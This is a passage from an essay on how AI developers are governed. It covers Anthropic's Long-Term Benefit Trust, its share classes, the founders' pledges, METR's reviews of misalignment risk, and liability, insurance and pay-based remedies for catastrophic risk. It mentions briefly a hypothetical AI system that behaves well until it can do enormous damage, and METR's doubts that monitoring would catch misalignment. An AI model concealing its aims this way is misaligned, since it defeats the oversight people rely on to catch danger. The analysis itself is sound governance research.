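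The Trust's formal power comes from a single Class T share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which this class of stock would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors over time. They can now elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats requires additional approval.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To halt a release, they would have to persuade the directors they elected to overrule the chief executive, or replace those directors with people who would. The trustees' lack of shares does not by itself make the directors disinterested, and the directors depend on managers for most of their information.

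Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In February 2026, the Trust gained the right to fill four seats, and its appointees became a majority in April, when it added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned the next month.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous author, describes the result. Three directors from the Trust sat with three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. On 7 October the trustees had still not replaced Kreps. For more than four months, their appointees could not have outvoted the chief executive if the other directors had supported him.

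A careful search for a director takes time, and the trustees might have hurried if they had expected a serious dispute. But a board may need to decide about a dangerous model within days, and a disinterested majority offers little protection if the decisive seat is empty then.

### The founders' share and the power to override

Anthropic's listing created an unusual division between money and votes. Its charter provides for five classes of shares.

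| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
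| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other shareholder matters. The founders' single Class F share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, however many more Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, so Amodei cannot control it alone. If there is no majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days.

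Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. These figures imply that each founder owned about 1.4% of the company before the listing, and all seven together about 10%. The founders' share of the general vote is therefore five times their share of the profits. In their study of dual-class companies, Masulis, Wang and Xie found that companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and their share of profits made more acquisitions that hurt shareholders.

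The division also limits some outside pressure to take risks. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, but neither can use those shares to vote for directors who would release products faster. Both also do business with Anthropic, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and late payments, although there is no sign that any have used them to pressure the company.

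It has long been unclear who can overrule the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic defended the provisions by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Critics saw a loophole, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, without the details, outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that shareholders opposed.

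Some of those details were still missing shortly before the listing. loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the Trust without its consent, and concluded that any such rule must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article from 22 October, called the Trust opaque and reported that it could block major decisions under undisclosed rules.

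Four days later, Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on that filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

If he is right, the main threat to the Trust now comes from insiders rather than outside investors. Insiders understand the technology and may be more willing than a pension fund to give up profit for safety. But many of them own shares and have spent years building the company, so they have both their money and their positions to protect. At OpenAI in 2023, employees threatened to leave and helped restore a chief executive whom disinterested directors had dismissed. Anthropic's founders and employees would not need to make that threat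 if they could change the trustees' powers by a vote.

### What does pledging 80% change?

Lichtenberg says each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offering price of $83, a holding of 240 million shares is worth about $20 billion. Giving away 80% would leave about $4 billion, still far more than a person could easily spend.

The pledge appears to be morally but not legally binding. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it. A general promise to give money away names no recipient who could sue. The founders' reputations give them a strong reason to keep their word, but they can change their minds until they transfer the shares.

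Even a binding pledge leaves a donor with a stake. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, each founder's holding would lose about $2 billion. About $400 million would come out of the money the founder is keeping and $1.6 billion out of future gifts. Someone who hopes to pay for malaria treatment or AI safety research could care a great deal about losing that $1.6 billion.

To see how much this matters in the launch model, suppose a leader who owns 5% of the company pledges to give away 80% of those shares and keep the rest. If a donated dollar is worth *w* times as much to the leader as a kept dollar, each dollar of gain is worth 0.2 + 0.8*w* kept dollars. The other numbers are the same as in the first case, where the leader broke even at 30.8% with 5% of the shares and at 8.3% with none.

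| Value of a donated dollar (*w*) | Equivalent personal stake | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 30.8% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 35.6% |

A leader who cares nothing for the causes becomes much more cautious, while one who values a donated dollar as highly as any other does not change. The last row may describe some billionaires, because another billion dollars would hardly improve their own lives but could save many other people's. Such leaders would probably give the money away anyway, so the pledge itself would not make them more reckless.

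Generous people may also care more about the people a disaster would harm. If the leader in the last row gave outsiders' losses five times as much weight as before, the break-even risk would fall from 35.6% to 12.8%. The pledge may therefore be more useful as evidence of a founder's character than as a change in incentives, though the evidence is imperfect because people can also give to gain status.

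The founders keep their control even if they give shares away. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven founders kept their pledges, they would own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. A mistake that cost shareholders $100 billion would then cost the founders personally about $2 billion.

A charity that is given Anthropic shares depends on the company's success until it sells them, as the OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI's. Anthropic's charitable fund held shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the Trust, so the trustees avoid the conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation's directors have.

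### What have the trustees changed?

The trustees' most visible achievement is their choice of directors. Besides Narasimhan, they have appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The three have run or overseen large organisations and may be harder to intimidate than a founder's friends, though none made a career in AI safety.

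The trustees' expertise has shifted in the same direction. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, whose research institute, RAND, studies AI and national security. Mowshowitz thinks the current Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His distinction is fair but may be a less serious criticism than it sounds. A trustee who knows how institutions fail can ask why managers want to shorten a test, and Stubbs has long experience judging scientific evidence. But someone without technical knowledge will find it harder to tell whether their answer makes sense.

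Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and managers on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. They reportedly gave advice on limiting the release of Mythos, a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because criminals could use it to hack. This is the best-known example of their influence on a safety decision.

It is hard to know how much that advice mattered. Managers may already have favoured a restricted release, which lowered the risk that the public would blame Anthropic for a wave of attacks. No case has become public in which managers wanted to go ahead, the trustees or their directors objected, and the company gave up money as a result. Such a case would be convincing evidence of the trustees' influence.

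Defenders of the arrangement reply that the Trust is there to step in if something goes wrong, not to help manage the company, so we should expect to see little of it while the company behaves well. The trustees also receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release, and Anthropic consults them on changes to its safety policy. Managers may prepare more carefully because they know outsiders will read those reports.

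That defence is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether a backstop is unused because it isn't needed or because it doesn't work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety policy thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders cannot see whether the trustees supported the changes, opposed them, or had too little information to do either. The trustees could publish a short account of their advice each year without revealing trade secrets.

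Trustees without shares also have to think about the company's survival. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a related private sale, so it could probably survive a short delay to a product, but a long one would be much harder to afford. A trustee who believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals may hesitate to weaken it, even when the risks would otherwise justify a pause.

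Mowshowitz found signs of this pressure in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He says it wants the whole industry to slow down together but will not slow down alone. He thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

His overall view is more mixed. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he praises the company for taking bold positions, sometimes to its own substantial detriment, and for building a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. The Trust may deserve some credit for the culture. But Anthropic's founders had strong views about safety before the Trust elected anyone, and they designed the Trust, so the culture may equally explain why the Trust exists.

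### A company's risk estimate and an outsider's

Anthropic also lets an outside group, METR, check some of its judgments. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and examines how companies manage the dangers. In late 2026 it published two reviews of the August risk report. The reviews offer a rare chance to compare how people who own shares in Anthropic and people who work outside it judge the same risk.

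The October review concerned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Its case was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the tests had missed it.

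Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

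This disagreement matters despite the shared conclusion. If today's models are safe because of good safeguards, the same safeguards may protect people from the next ones, but if the models are safe only because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, that protection will disappear as they improve.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

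On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This moved the company towards METR's position within days, although it may already have been planning the announcement.

In both reviews, the company's assessment was more reassuring than the outsiders'. The experiments on self-serving bias would lead us to expect this, particularly about automated research, because so much of Anthropic's business depends on it. However, two disagreements are too few to establish a bias. METR made its November assessment after seeing several more months of evidence. Its staff also have their own motives, because an organisation that exists to find dangers gets little attention when it reports none.

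### How independent is METR?

METR relies on donations and has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. It therefore has no direct financial reason to approve a model. Its rules on other conflicts are harder to establish, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he became one of Anthropic's first trustees.

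Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, which normally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict. He also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The first objection has some force even though METR takes no fee. Friendship can make it unpleasant to deliver bad news, and disclosing a friendship does not oblige anyone to step aside.

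METR's published criticism is evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. Evaluators who wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have said publicly that its report was inadequate. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to see private information, so it has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. It is in a similar position to an official who hopes for a job in the industry, except that METR hopes for access.

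For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. For the November review, METR also saw extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

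That right to disclose redactions proved useful in the companion study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it feared the details could help other developers move faster. Publishing the evidence might indeed have increased the danger, but readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of what supported it.

Amodei promised closer supervision in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Embedded evaluators should notice problems that never reach a written report. But unlike bank supervisors, they would have no legal power to order changes, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

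METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it. The trustees could help by letting METR's staff report concerns to them privately, and by removing directors who allowed managers to restrict METR's access.

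## Would making leaders bear losses work better than removing their gains?

Anthropic's trustees would gain no money if a dangerous product succeeded, but they would also lose none if it caused a disaster. Some critics of financial disinterest think the lack of losses matters more. They would let leaders keep their profits but make them share the losses.

### Sharing the harm

Taleb and Sandis (2013) give the best-known version of this view in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. They argue that anyone whose actions could harm others, even with a small probability, should bear some of the damage. Their favourite precedent is Hammurabi's code, a Babylonian law about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector can find out, and the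 law gave him a reason to act on that knowledge.

Their argument assumes that the worst losses are rare, so a good track record reveals little about them. It also assumes that people who keep the gains and escape the losses will seek out such risks. For example, a fund manager might receive a tenth of each year's gain and lose the job after the first losing year. A cautious strategy has a 90% chance each year of earning $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. A reckless one has a 95% chance of earning $11 million and a 5% chance of losing $400 million.

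The reckless strategy loses nearly $10 million a year on average, but the manager can expect 19 good years from it before the first bad one, compared with nine from the cautious strategy. The manager's expected total pay is therefore $20.9 million instead of $9 million, however large the loss is. If the manager also had to cover a tenth of the loss, they could expect to make $7 million from the cautious strategy and lose $19.1 million on the reckless one.

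Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to losses removes bad risk-takers as well as deterring them. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, while a forecaster who loses nothing by being wrong can give bad advice for decades. This removal works for dangers that recur on a small scale, but it helps little against a one-time catastrophe because it happens only after the harm is done.

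Under Taleb and Sandis's rule, people can be exposed to losses without owning shares. Damage to reputation and future earnings also counts, so a salaried surgeon may have plenty of exposure. Taleb and Sandis are more worried about officials whose decisions cause delayed harm that nobody can trace to them. They call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies may take more risk. The bank chiefs who lost fortunes in 2008 may be examples of this overconfidence.

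### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

Between 1863 and 1935, many American bank shareholders could lose more than they had invested. Under the usual rule, called double liability, if a bank failed, the owner of shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose the purchase price and owe up to $1,000 more. Some states kept ordinary limited liability for the banks they regulated, so researchers can compare banks under the two rules.

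In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, Esty (1998) used data from 1900 to 1915 and found that banks under stricter liability had less volatile shares and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when owners with limited liability have the most reason to gamble. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, also found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once.

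The Great Depression was a much harder test. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states. The distress rate was 29% higher among banks with limited liability, so if 20 of every 100 banks with stricter liability had run into trouble, about 26 of every 100 with limited liability would have. The result held when they allowed for differences between local economies by using nationally regulated banks, which faced the same rules everywhere. In 1928 the banks with double liability had not borrowed less or held more cash than the others, so their advantage may have come from making safer loans or from gambling less once the losses began.

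*Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* found that banks whose shareholders were liable for more of the losses also appeared to take less risk between 1878 and 1912. Some studies of double liability don't find this, possibly because depositors who expect shareholders to cover a bank's losses have less reason to withdraw their money from a reckless one.

### Bankers and their wives' money

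Many of the shareholders who faced double liability did not run the bank. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, came closer to testing what happens when managers have less to lose. They studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880. New state laws protected the property a woman brought to her marriage from her husband's debts, but only for couples who married after the law took effect, so some marriages in this period were protected and others were not.

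If a banker had $10,000 of his own and his wife had brought $15,000 to the marriage, his creditors could take $25,000 under the old law but only $10,000 under the new one. The couple would still gain as much if the bank did well. The laws therefore reduced bankers' losses without changing their gains, and they did so for reasons unrelated to banking.

Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Men who married later were probably younger, and younger bankers may be bolder, but age alone would not easily explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

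This is some of the best evidence in the debate because it concerns the people who made the decisions and a change they did not negotiate with their employers. But a family's wealth could partly cover the losses in this case, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Modern companies rarely put an executive's family home at risk, but they can hold back part of an executive's pay for several years or use a clawback, which is a right to demand back money already paid. In 2017 Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million from two former executives after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

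Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses that executives received because the company's accounts were wrong, even if the executives did nothing wrong themselves. This rule gives executives a reason to check the accounts, but not the safety of products or plants. A fatal accident at a company with accurate accounts would not trigger it.

Executives may also respond to a narrow clawback by switching to conduct that doesn't trigger it. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that managers manipulated their accounts less at companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks. But those managers did more to reach profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research. A clawback for reported safety incidents could similarly lead to fewer reports instead of fewer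 incidents.

Pensions and deferred pay that a company owes its chief executive seem to encourage caution more broadly. American companies first had to disclose these sums in detail in 2007. Wei and Yermack (2011), in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, found that where the disclosed sums were large, the company's bonds rose in price, its shares fell, and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected these chief executives to be cautious, which benefits lenders more than shareholders.

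Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* that banks whose chief executives held more of this kind of pay in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the crisis that followed. But cautious banks may have preferred to pay their chief executives this way, so the marriage laws are better evidence of cause and effect.

Both kinds of pay have a time limit. After 2008, British regulators made some senior bankers wait up to seven years for the last of their bonuses, and they have since shortened the wait. An executive whose decision causes harm after 20 years will have collected the money long before then.

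### Harm a thousand times the leader's wealth

Leaders can lose no more than they have, so Shavell's argument about limited assets applies to them as well as to companies.

A chief executive with $10 million might be responsible for a product that could do $10 billion of harm. If a safety measure would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it is worth $50 million to everyone else. If a disaster would cost her everything she has, the measure reduces her own expected loss by 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000. She does better without the measure if it would cost her more than that, perhaps by delaying the product and reducing her bonus. Raising the penalty to $10 billion would change nothing, because she could still pay only $10 million.

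Shavell showed that penalizing only carelessness gives a stronger incentive. If taking the required measure exempted her from the penalty, it would remove her entire 1% chance of ruin and so be worth $100,000 to her. That is twice as much as before but still far below $50 million. Such a penalty also requires a court or regulator that knows which measures she should have taken.

Prison or Hammurabi's death penalty would add to what a leader could lose, but one person's punishment can't grow in proportion to the number of people killed. Punishment also requires survivors to impose it. If AI killed everyone, the leader responsible would die too, so such leaders already stand to lose as much as anyone else, without any new law. But they are risking eight billion other lives along with their own.

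### Compulsory insurance

One response is to charge people for the risk before anything goes wrong. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay $1,000 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so more people will decide that the activity isn't worth its risks.

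Insurance can also encourage care, but only if the insurer can see how careful each person is. Cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save the uninsured person $100 on average, but would take $500 off the premium of someone with $500,000 of cover. If the insurer cannot tell who is careful, everyone pays the same premium and the insured have less reason to take precautions. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require people to own a minimum amount before they can take part, although this shuts out some who would do more good than harm.

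*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for companies that develop the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, whether or not it had been careless. The rule would cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as those that did.

Trout works for an AI insurer, but his own estimates show that developers would struggle to get enough cover. He estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He suggests requiring cover of around $2 billion or more, but insurers told him even a few hundred million might cost 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer cover beyond $500 million, so developers would have to set up a jointly owned insurer,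 as nuclear operators did, or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against hacking, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards, and that a crude premium based on a company's size would still discourage it from expanding too fast. He concedes that insurers have failed badly with dangers they had not thought of, and that nobody can sell insurance against extinction. He expects insurance to do little about the problem of limited assets at the richest AI companies, which could pay $20 billion themselves. He thinks it would help more by restraining overconfident founders and a race for customers.

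### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind linked to catastrophe, the company would owe punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' own losses.

Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but no company could pay $1 trillion. If the release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage, a court could add $1 billion to the award for that accident. The company would then face an expected extra cost of $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster, and might well be able to pay the $1 billion.

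American law would have to change first. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary, explains that courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that could have happened but didn't. He thinks this change is more likely to come through legislation. Someone would also have to estimate the probability, which the example sets at 1 in 10,000. If one expert said 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in a million, the extra damages in the example would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second.

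Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without preventing a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this and would award the extra damages mainly for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. He also admits that the scheme works poorly if companies expect few near misses. For example, if an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident for which courts could award the extra damages.

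Other lawyers doubt that lawsuits should have such a large role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, a view Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making companies liable without proof of carelessness could leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

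The company, not its leader, also pays the premiums and damages. A chief executive with a large shareholding would lose money from a $1 billion award, but one with a fixed salary and no shares would be hurt only if it threatened their job. Divesting can therefore weaken these remedies. Fines on a city's water department have the same weakness, because they don't reduce the salary of the department's head. A company that removes its leader's shares needs another way to make large awards matter to them, such as deferred pay that shrinks when the company has to pay damages.

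### Fear of ruin and hidden warnings

Heavy personal penalties can discourage leaders from reporting a problem. Suppose a chief executive finds a flaw in a product already on sale. Announcing it will cost her a $2 million bonus. If she keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance of a disaster, for which she would pay a $10 million penalty, so silence costs her $1 million on average. If she thinks only of money, she will keep quiet. If the company let people who report early keep their bonuses, keeping quiet would cost her more than reporting the flaw.

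The US aviation regulator adopted a similar approach after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The regulator then created a scheme under which pilots who promptly report an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA collects the reports and removes the names. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so pilots still have good reason to avoid both.

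The New England bankers with less to lose were slower to admit losses, which is a reason not to exaggerate the problem. A banker who will eventually have to pay for a bad loan has a reason to deal with it while it is small. Concealment becomes more tempting once the likely loss exceeds everything the leader owns, because the leader would not have to pay for any further losses.

### Using both remedies

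The table compares divesting, which reduces what a leader gains from success, with a penalty that adds a personal loss of $20 million after a disaster. It uses the first case of the launch model, where the risk that would be best for everyone was 8.7%.

| Leader | Break-even risk if status is worth $1 million | Break-even risk if status is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 5% of the shares | 30.8% | 52.6% |
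| Keeps the shares but faces the penalty | 15.2% | 30.9% |
| Gives up the shares | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| Gives up the shares and faces the penalty | 3.1% | 24.4% |

Divesting works better on a leader whose main reason to launch is money, while making leaders bear losses works better on one who wants status, because the penalty counts against every reason for launching. Applying both to a leader who mainly wants money makes that leader more cautious than would be best for everyone.

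These figures are for leaders who know the true risk. In Mayraz's theory of wishful thinking, people with more to lose from a disaster have a stronger motive to believe it won't happen. With the same invented degree of optimism as before, the leader who keeps the shares and values status at $1 million would launch at any true risk up to 50%. The penalty would lower that limit to 48%, divesting would lower it to 13%, and both together would lower it to 11%.

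The New England bankers with more to lose took less risk, which suggests that wishful thinking does not usually cancel so much of a penalty's effect. But they were judging loans, and had seen many loans go bad. Wishful thinking can distort judgment much more when the disaster has never happened, so a company that threatens its chief executive with ruin should have someone else estimate the danger.
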